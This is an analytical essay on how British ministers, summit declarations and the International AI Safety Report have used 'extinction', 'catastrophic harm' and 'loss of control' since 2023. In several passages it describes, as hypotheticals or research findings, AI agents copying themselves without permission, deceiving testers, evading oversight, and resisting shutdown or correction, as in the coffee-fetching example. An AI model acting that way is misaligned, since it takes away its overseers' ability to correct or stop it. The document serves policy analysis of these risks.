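# "Extinction", "catastrophic harm" and "loss of control": how governments have described extreme AI risk since 2023

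## British ministers on extinction, from Sunak in 2023 to Burnham's government in 2026

Since 2023 governments have described their fears about advanced AI in speeches, summit declarations, expert reports and laws. These fears mostly concern what officials call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and range from cheaper cyberattacks to the end of the human species. The main terms for the most extreme risks are "extinction", "catastrophic harm" and "loss of control". Politicians and journalists often use these terms interchangeably, although they have different meanings and the risks they describe require different policies.

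"Extinction" came into government speech largely through a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts and executives signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models. Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive, also signed, according to Fortune (2026). The statement gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. That presumably made it easier to sign for people who disagree about all three, but it also left politicians who quoted it to supply those details themselves.

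### An outcome, a severity and a mechanism

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister who prepared a lecture on the economics of extinction, defined it as "the complete loss of our species", according to de Silva in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. Under this definition, a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count as extinction. "Existential risk" is wider because it also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild. AI researchers use an even looser term, "p(doom)", for their personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some of them mean literal extinction while others count wider disasters, so two people who both answer "20%" may be talking about different events.

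"Catastrophic" means that a harm is very large, whether it starts with a terrorist, a software fault, a war or an AI system that nobody can switch off. "Loss of control" refers to a mechanism, AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and does not specify how much damage follows.

AI can contribute to a catastrophe without causing extinction or escaping human control. Suppose a small group wants to build a dangerous virus but lacks the expertise. It asks an AI model for help with the design and then the laboratory steps, and the model answers each question. The group releases the virus and millions of people die. This is a catastrophe by any standard, but it is extinction only if nobody survives. Nobody lost control of the AI either, because the model did what its users wanted and its developer could have shut it down at any time during the project. On some definitions, a loss of control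 can also happen without a catastrophe. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto outside computers and run there for a week against its developer's wishes, but do nothing worse than run up a bill before engineers find it.

In his lecture, Leigh named rogue AI and an engineered pandemic as the most likely ways for humanity to die out in the next hundred years. The two threats need different remedies. To guard against an engineered pandemic, a government would want to restrict what models will explain about pathogens and who can order the materials. For rogue AI, it would want to be able to monitor and interrupt the systems, and to limit how far they can act or improve themselves without a person involved. A minister who talks only about "extinction" hasn't said which of these problems the government means to work on.

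### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

Rishi Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) is the best-known example of a head of government citing the 2023 extinction statement. He spoke at the Royal Society in London, six days before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said it would have been easier to give a speech about AI's opportunities, but that the responsible thing was to begin with its dangers.

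Sunak lists the dangers in order of increasing severity and decreasing likelihood. He says AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. Terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through what is sometimes known as superintelligence. He mentions extinction last, by quoting the statement, which he credits to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

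Sunak described the loss of control in his own words but quoted AI experts on extinction. The word "extinction" occurs once in the speech, inside that quotation, and "catastrophic" and "existential" do not occur. He introduced the quotation with "indeed", which makes it sound like support for his claim about losing control, although the 2023 extinction statement contains nothing about control or superintelligence.

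He then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that however unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and that when so many of the biggest developers were themselves issuing the warnings, leaders had a duty to act.

Sunak mainly proposed to find out more about the risks. He said that only the companies were testing their own models, and that governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce and would now set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, a state body that would examine new models for everything from bias and misinformation "through to the most extreme risks of all". At Bletchley he would press for the first international statement on the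 nature of the risks and propose an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The International AI Safety Report grew out of that proposal. Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, as a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

This fits oddly with the sentence he had just quoted. Few governments would rely on the goodwill of reactor builders for nuclear safety until the science had settled, and the British testers would depend on access that Sunak said the companies had "trusted" the UK with. In his defence, a law drafted in late 2023 would have had to name thresholds and tests that hardly existed yet, and a testing institute was a way to develop them. But Sunak treated uncertainty as a reason to delay legislation, though not spending, and he didn't say in the speech how much evidence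 would justify legislating.

The government published its analysis of the risks on the same day, including an assessment that drew on the intelligence agencies. These papers were more careful than the speech. The Government Office for Science wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems if they were misaligned (tending to act against the intentions of the people responsible for them) or poorly controlled, but that many experts thought this highly unlikely. For such a threat to arise, it wrote, an AI system would need to gain or be given control over something with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and would need to defeat attempts to stop it. The main discussion paper, from the technology department, had a separate part on loss of control and described two routes to it. People might hand over more and more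 decisions to AI systems until they could not easily take them back, or the systems themselves might work to reduce human control. Later texts call these routes passive and active loss of control.

In October 2023, British officials said they lacked the evidence to dismiss the possibility of human extinction from AI, and they gave this as their reason for building an institute. A government can say that a danger "cannot be ruled out" without believing that it is likely, but headlines about Sunak and human extinction tended to omit that distinction.

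### Kyle, and an institute renamed

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed six days after the speech, referred to "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. British ministers continued to use much the same language after Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Peter Kyle, the new government's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". This is easier to defend than Sunak's claim, which linked loss of control to extinction. A minister who calls extinction a real possibility needs to explain how everyone could die, whereas calling a loss of control catastrophic only requires believing that very capable systems beyond anyone's control could do enormous damage.

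In February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

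The change removed bias and misinformation, which Sunak had expressly included in the institute's job, and many people took it as a retreat from safety in general. But Kyle cut the milder harms in Sunak's range. The harms he listed are nearly the same as those Sunak named before turning to superintelligence, and both lists include child abuse. Loss of control was not prominent, because "security" suggests an enemy misusing a tool more readily than a tool that stops obeying. The institute did not drop the subject, and brought it back to Downing Street in late 2026.

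### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and appointed Kanishka Narayan as Britain's first dedicated AI minister. Richard Whittle, a professor of AI and public policy at Salford, noted in *Expert comment* (2026) that Narayan mentioned "real risks" when announcing his appointment, meaning risks to jobs and from the pace of change rather than extinction.

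In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. An online panic followed. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), attributed it to millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a new treaty. Jones took no side on whether the talk of extinction was a real alarm or "marketing hype" before a stock market listing, but said governments had to step in either way.

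Burnham himself addressed the risk on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne said that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" and that this created "a new risk of loss of control". He asked what Burnham would do about it and about AI-enabled attacks. Although Burnham was answering a question, he was in effect making an announcement. He had brought a letter from the AI Security Institute to read from, said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and later told Byrne that these were not off-the-cuff comments. Downing Street released a prepared statement the same afternoon.

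Henry de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's director and its director of research, wrote the letter, titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passage Burnham chose as their conclusion, they wrote that AI could outrun people's "ability to oversee and control" it if nothing changes. They believed this but remained "highly uncertain", and they called the consequences for harm "potentially significant". Josh Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes two further points from the letter. The first is that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The second is that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, might arrive only once the process was under way. If the second point is right, waiting for proof could mean acting too late,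 which partly answers Sunak's question about legislating before anyone understands the technology.

Some of the supporting evidence concerned only AI's use in hacking. The institute had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months together, and that an attack which had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline appeared to have used AI tools. These figures are good evidence that AI is getting better at hacking and that more people are using it to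 hack. They bear only indirectly on whether AI will escape human control, because criminals who use AI to hack are still controlling it.

A Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), wrongly attributes to the institute's letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself, after he has finished reading out a passage in which the institute slightly more cautiously called the extent of the process "highly uncertain".

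"Control" also had two meanings that day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control", which refers to control over AI development. It then set out a principle that AI should do "what we want" and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in, which refers to control over the finished systems. It is possible to have one without the other, since a company might fully automate its research and still produce an obedient model, or employ hundreds of engineers and produce a disobedient one. Burnham's case depends on a link between the two, which is that AI improving itself without direction may do so in ways people can't understand or "guarantee we could control". This prediction is plausible, but the institute's uncertainty applies to it.

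His other three principles were openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a "force for good" and away from "bad actors". Burnham wanted the G20 group of the world's largest economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and credited Sunak with founding the institute.

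Burnham treated loss of control as a less remote danger than Sunak had, but described its result in milder terms. Sunak called it "most unlikely" and went on to speak of extinction, while Burnham said it could happen on the present course and went on to speak of "significant harm". Burnham's reassurance was much like Sunak's. He said he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest "that all is doom".

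Abroad, the American government was the obvious obstacle. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, contrasted the speech with a September post in which President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham told the committee he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. At home, Byrne welcomed the principles but questioned whether the labs would really go along with them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the labs were worried and had told him that intervention was needed. Reuters reported that he also conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

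### Narayan and the return of the word

Two days later, on the morning of 2 December, David Lynch (2026) reported for the Press Association that Narayan "has suggested he is worried" about the possibility of human extinction, a word Downing Street had left out of its statement. The headline, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, is firmer than Lynch's sentence. Lynch tied the remark to Burnham's appearance before the committee. Diana Powell (2026), in *Ai Apocalypse*, uses a stronger phrase, describing Narayan as "incredibly worried" about AI-led human extinction, and places the remark on Times Radio. Powell was retelling a column by the journalist Emma Brockes, so the quotation is third-hand.

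In both versions, Narayan's own words are about being worried, and "extinction" is the journalist's description of what worried him. Neither version shows whether he raised the subject or an interviewer asked him about it. This matters because a minister who volunteers that AI may wipe out humanity is making a choice about the government's message. If the question comes up on live radio, a minister has few good answers, and denying any worry would have sounded strange two days after the prime minister's warning.

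What Narayan said that autumn makes it more likely that his answer was prompted, though it doesn't prove it. In late September, after the talk of an "extinction-level event", Kamal Ahmed interviewed him for Fortune in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (2026). *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked about the former Anthropic researcher's warning, he said the risks had grown and countries must build their defences. Days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He may have changed his mind over the next two months, which included the institute's letter and the attack on the benefits system,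 or he may equally have thought all along that extinction was possible but that dwelling on it was bad politics.

Narayan's advice to the public on the morning of 2 December was about a different risk, cyberattacks. He suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", Will Barker reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

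## The summit declarations, from Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

Unlike a minister's speech, a summit declaration needs wording that every signatory government accepts. Governments agreed on such texts at four global AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the texts contains the words "extinction" or "existential", or the exact phrase "loss of control". The Bletchley and Seoul texts describe loss of control in other words, but the idea is absent from the Paris and New Delhi texts.

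### Bletchley and the draft behind it

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the benefits of AI and everyday concerns such as fairness, bias and privacy. It turns to frontier AI in the fourth paragraph, where the 28 countries and the EU agreed that "substantial risks" might arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

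Deliberate harm comes from misuse, and unintentional harm from misalignment. The governments didn't say how bad either kind could get on its own, so a signatory could take "catastrophic" to refer to an AI system that escapes human control, a pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help, or both.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. These are mostly areas in which people misuse AI, and the declaration contains no example of a control problem.

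The dates don't support the idea that other countries forced Britain to retreat to "catastrophic" after Sunak quoted the 2023 extinction statement in a speech six days before the summit. Bloomberg saw a draft from 16 October, ten days before the speech, and reported that Sunak was pushing other nations to label AI capable of "catastrophic harm" (Fortune, 2023). Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, the day before he spoke.

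Before the summit, negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" from Britain's draft but weakened its description of how the harm could arise. In the sentence The Edge Singapore quoted, the draft referred to "significant, even catastrophic" harm from the models' "most dangerous capabilities". The final version changed "significant" to "serious" and "most dangerous" to "most significant". The wording on control changed more. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), the draft described active loss of control, with AI systems that could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The final text refers only to "issues of control", a much vaguer phrase.

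None of these reports describes a government proposing the word "extinction" or striking it out. It is reasonable to infer that 28 countries, including China, and the EU could never have agreed on it, since a vaguer word is easier to sign. It is not obvious that China was the obstacle, though. Fortune (2023) reported from the summit that Chinese academics, who do not negotiate for Beijing, had backed a stronger statement naming "existential risk to humanity". And if Britain was already writing "catastrophic" in mid-October, it may never have asked for a stronger word. British government papers that month noted that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, so officials had reason to avoid "extinction" without any foreign pressure.

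Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, gives a less flattering account. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the extinction statement left policymakers embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety", a term loose enough to cover both those fears and ordinary security problems. MacCarthy names no official who reasoned this way, but the account fits a declaration in which both camps could find their own concerns.

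In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that the declaration did not allude to AI takeover or to everyone dying. The reader still found the wording slightly better than expected and gave it "maybe B+".

### "Severe" risks in Seoul

Governments agreed three texts in Seoul in May 2024, all of which are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration and a statement on safety research, neither of which describes a particular danger. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which describes risks more specifically than any other text in the summit series.

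The Seoul Ministerial Statement drops the word "catastrophic" and refers instead to "severe risks", without defining "severe". Its first example is a model that could meaningfully help "non-state actors" develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission.

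The second example describes loss of control without using the term, and it is much clearer than Bletchley's "issues". The distinction between capability and propensity is also useful, because a model may be able to deceive its testers without tending to do so. Only the tendency would count as misalignment, a word the ministers also used. They cautioned that they needed more empirical data on the most autonomous systems.

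The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A model that could talk an amateur through making a nerve agent would be over the threshold even if its developer had added a filter that makes it refuse, because the risk is assessed without the filter. The government would then have to ask whether the filter works. A threshold like this shows when a model needs safeguards, but doesn't by itself ban anything.

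In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers had said only that they would work with companies and researchers on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Still, this set a task with a deadline, which Bletchley had not done.

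China, Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are not among the countries whose ministers signed in Seoul. China's absence may have made it easier for the other governments to be specific about control, but they had also had six more months to think about it, and it's hard to separate the two effects.

### What the Paris statement left out

France renamed the next summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and used it to attract investment as much as to discuss policy. The final statement, available on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists as signatories the EU, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China and India.

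The statement uses "safe" as one of several adjectives for what AI should be, along with "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". The signatories also wanted a "global reflection" to cover questions including safety, sustainable development, gender equality and intellectual property. In the longest passage on safety, which is three sentences, they agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential, and took note of the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They then promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the statement's only use of the word "risks".

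The Paris declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, human control, or misuse in general. It also omits the thresholds due in time for Paris, without explanation. Companies did somewhat better on their promise in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that all the major Western developers had now issued one, though he thought little of some of the frameworks. But the organisers left any follow-up out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit, was covered in a side event.

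JD Vance, the vice-president in the new American administration, spoke on the second day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which he noted had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He spoke instead about "AI opportunity" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

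### The reported American demand

The main evidence that the Americans had the risk language removed is a report in The Times. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, relays it in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), writing that the United States had reportedly stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, lists the same three American objections in the same order, so it looks more like a second retelling of one report than independent confirmation.

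Even if the Times report is accurate, the demand mostly failed. The statement still covers the environment, with a new observatory to track AI's energy use, and it cites UN resolutions and the UN's Global Digital Compact. Of the three subjects, only existential risk is absent, and it was already absent from a draft dated 30 January, which the newsletter Transformer published in full in *Leaked*. That draft has the same single mention of risks as the final statement. All the EU's member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Times report came out on 10 February, the first day of the summit.

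The dates fit a French decision to leave existential risk out of the text at least as well as they fit American pressure. President Trump had taken office on 20 January, so the Americans would have had ten days to get it removed before the leaked draft. That is possible, but the French organisers had little need of persuasion, since Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". A commentary in The Straits Times grants that France set the overall tone but says chiefly American pressure pushed discussion of risk into the back rooms. That may be right about the event, as distinct from the text.

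### Why Britain and America refused to sign

The Paris declaration's missing risk language and the two refusals to sign it are separate matters, though accounts of the summit often conflate them. Britain complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A government spokesperson told the BBC that "this isn't about the US" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

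America's reasons are less certain because it gave no formal explanation. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* (2025) that the Trump administration opposed the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed to remove it. Mowshowitz concluded bitterly that the Americans had demanded silence on the worst risks, got it, and still refused to sign because of wording about diversity.

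If these accounts are right, Britain thought the statement had too little about security, while the United States thought it had too much about inclusion. Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington's lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told The Times it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Britain's complaint was accurate, however, because the statement does not mention national security. But the complaint does not show that Britain wanted existential risk put back, since "harder questions around national security" could easily mean hackers and bioweapons, the first things Kyle listed when he renamed the AI Safety Institute a few days later.

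Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also attended Bletchley but are missing from the list of signatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries refused to sign, but the list alone doesn't show whether these four refused or just didn't get around to signing.

### Negligence or a welcome change

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, calling the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that words without substance were "a step backwards" for international collaboration.

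Tegmark is plainly right about the wording. Nine months after ministers wrote about models that deceive people and copy themselves, their governments agreed to work on information integrity. He also argued that countries declined to sign because the text was weak, which matches Britain's stated reason but not the one reported for America. Whether "negligence" is fair depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Even a reader who thinks it very unlikely could object that governments set themselves a task in Seoul and then dropped it without saying so.

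John Tasioulas and two colleagues at Oxford, Cofone and Green, disagreed. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* (2025), they called the declaration a "welcome shift" from the rhetoric about existential threats at earlier summits, particularly Bletchley. They preferred its attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. But they did not consider the summit a success, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

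Their description fits the speeches and headlines around Bletchley better than the declaration itself, which doesn't mention existential threats and discusses human rights, fairness and bias before frontier AI. They are right that the signatories in Paris gave more space to work and the environment, but much of what the signatories agreed to do on those subjects was gather and share information. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms" either. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, thought that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

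MacCarthy went further than the Oxford authors and hoped that Paris would permanently marginalise speculation about existential risk, which in MacCarthy's view had always distracted from the "real and urgent" dangers of advanced models. These were amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of cyberattack, and disinformation. This is a respectable position but a strange reason to praise the Paris statement, which mentions only one of these dangers, disinformation, under the name of information integrity. The governments at Bletchley had named all three, and the ministers in Seoul had singled out the weapons. MacCarthy also wrote that Seoul had dealt with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", but two of the three main parts of the ministerial statement are about innovation and inclusivity.

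If the drafters wanted to move from speculative threats to present ones, they cut too much. They could have deleted the sentence about evading human oversight and kept the one about biological weapons.

### New Delhi and after

In mid-2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Canada and issued their own statement on AI. It does not use the word "safety", according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025).

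India hosted the fourth global summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India's priorities were access to AI, skills and economic growth, and the declaration follows seven themes, or "chakras", that reflect them. The full text, available in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it no longer mentions information integrity either.

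The New Delhi declaration comes closest to a warning in its section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the wording is similar to Bletchley's but weaker. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and praised "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short declaration.

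The security section already had this form in a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so nobody weakened it during the summit itself.

America and Britain both endorsed the declaration this time, as did China, Russia and Iran. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU, about three times as many countries as at Bletchley. The vague wording presumably helped to win them over. The declaration also omits the terms that had reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris: "inclusive", "sustainable", "environment" and "United Nations". In November 2026 Burnham proposed that the G20 agree principles on keeping AI under human control, a subject none of these declarations had touched on for two and a half years.

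## What the International AI Safety Report means by "loss of control"

The summit declarations stopped discussing control after Seoul, but an expert report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park has discussed it in every edition. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second shortly before the New Delhi summit. Researchers often start from this series' definition of "loss of control", although it has changed twice.

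### Who writes the report

Bengio chairs the project, with support from a secretariat shared by the AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The number of contributing experts grew from 75 in 2024 to 96 in 2025 and more than 100 in 2026. Governments nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content and recommend no policies. Each edition includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

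The report's wording matters because governments choose many of its reviewers. In 2025, China's nominee came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and America's from the Department of Commerce. A government that nominated a reviewer can't easily dismiss the report as someone else's propaganda, even though it hasn't endorsed the text. The 2026 edition doesn't list the United States among the nominating countries, which leaves 29 of the original 30.

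Narayan, then minister for AI and online safety, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition ten months before journalists reported his worry about human extinction. The report discusses human extinction, but his foreword mentions neither extinction nor loss of control.

### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

The interim report described scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. Agents are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it. It defined control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. The 2026 edition kept the part about "anyone's control" but replaced "no clear path"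 with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The 2025 definition depends on whether people have a clear path to regaining control, and the 2026 definition on how much harm or effort regaining it would take. If an AI system spread through data centres across Europe, and engineers knew they could remove it by switching them all off for a month, they would have a clear path to regaining control, so this arguably wouldn't be a loss of control under the 2025 definition. It would be under the 2026 definition, because a month without those data centres would be ruinous. The 2026 definition also excludes some cases that the 2025 definition may include, such as an agent that vanishes onto unknown servers, leaving nobody with a clear path to regaining control, but is easily deleted when an engineer happens to find it a week later.

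Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University builds an emergency plan on the new wording, which is more useful to planners than "no clear path" because it separates cases where recovery would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the costly cases, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, wants governments to have plans for containing the system, removing the threat and then rebuilding. A response plan is useless if recovery is impossible, so conditions have to be changed beforehand, for example by giving people physical controls that can rapidly shut down energy infrastructure.

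Cost is a kind of severity, so "loss of control", which used to describe only a mechanism, now includes a threshold of harm. The International AI Safety Report gives no figure for "extremely" costly.

Not all experts have adopted the change. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda that complements the International AI Safety Report, still defines loss of control by the absence of a "clear path to regaining control" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the edition, which was published in July. Bengio helped to lead both documents, which came out in the same year.

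### Extinction as the worst case

The interim report's section on loss of control used the word "extinction" only when quoting the 2023 extinction statement, and noted that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. Eight months later, the 2025 edition cited the same statement but said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that had led people to sign it. Both descriptions can be true, because signatories could have been worried about loss of control even though the statement did not explicitly mention it.

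Both full editions then use the word "extinction" directly, reporting that some experts give credence to "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of ...". Marginalisation presumably means that people survive but no longer decide much about their future, which would make it an existential risk without extinction. So the report gave extinction more prominence between 2024 and 2025, while governments were leaving it out of their summit declarations.

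The International AI Safety Report did not treat extinction as the usual result of losing control of AI. The 2025 edition gave one analogy for each side of the argument. Human control over the environment has threatened other species, and AI systems beyond human control might threaten people in a similar way. On the other hand, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2025 edition acknowledged that researchers had described the routes from a loss of control to a catastrophe only "in broad strokes". This is a weakness in the argument that loss of control could lead to extinction, and the 2026 edition still listed a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence.

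### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition distinguishes passive from active loss of control, as the British discussion paper of October 2023 did, and adds reasons why each might happen. In a passive loss, people stop overseeing AI systems because the decisions are too fast or complex to check, or because they have come to trust the systems. A benefits office might begin by reviewing every decision its AI makes, then review one in a hundred, and after ten years employ nobody who could do the job without it. Competition makes this more likely, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

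In an active loss of control, AI systems might hide what they are doing or make themselves hard to shut down. The more common worry is that they would do this because they are misaligned, but someone could also tell them to. The International AI Safety Report quotes one founding figure of machine learning who thinks that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

By 2026, the report had reduced passive loss of control to a footnote and moved part of the subject to a section on human autonomy. Its definition of loss of control still fits the passive kind, perhaps better than before, because an office that has forgotten how to work without AI can regain control only at great expense. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, instead counts passive loss and adds "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

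### What an active loss of control would require

The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists two requirements for loss of control. An AI system would need capabilities that let it undermine control, and it would have to use them. The 2026 report adds a third, that people deploy the system somewhere it has the opportunity to use them.

The capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control include deceiving people, planning over long periods, evading oversight and copying itself to other machines. Nobody knows which combination would be enough.

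Whether a system would use these capabilities is harder to judge, but it wouldn't need to be malicious to do so. In one experiment that both full editions describe, researchers trained an AI to pick up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI still went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect coins. A much more capable system with a wrongly learned goal might also have a reason to resist correction, since most goals are harder to achieve if somebody can interfere. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have an incentive to prevent its owner from switching it off.

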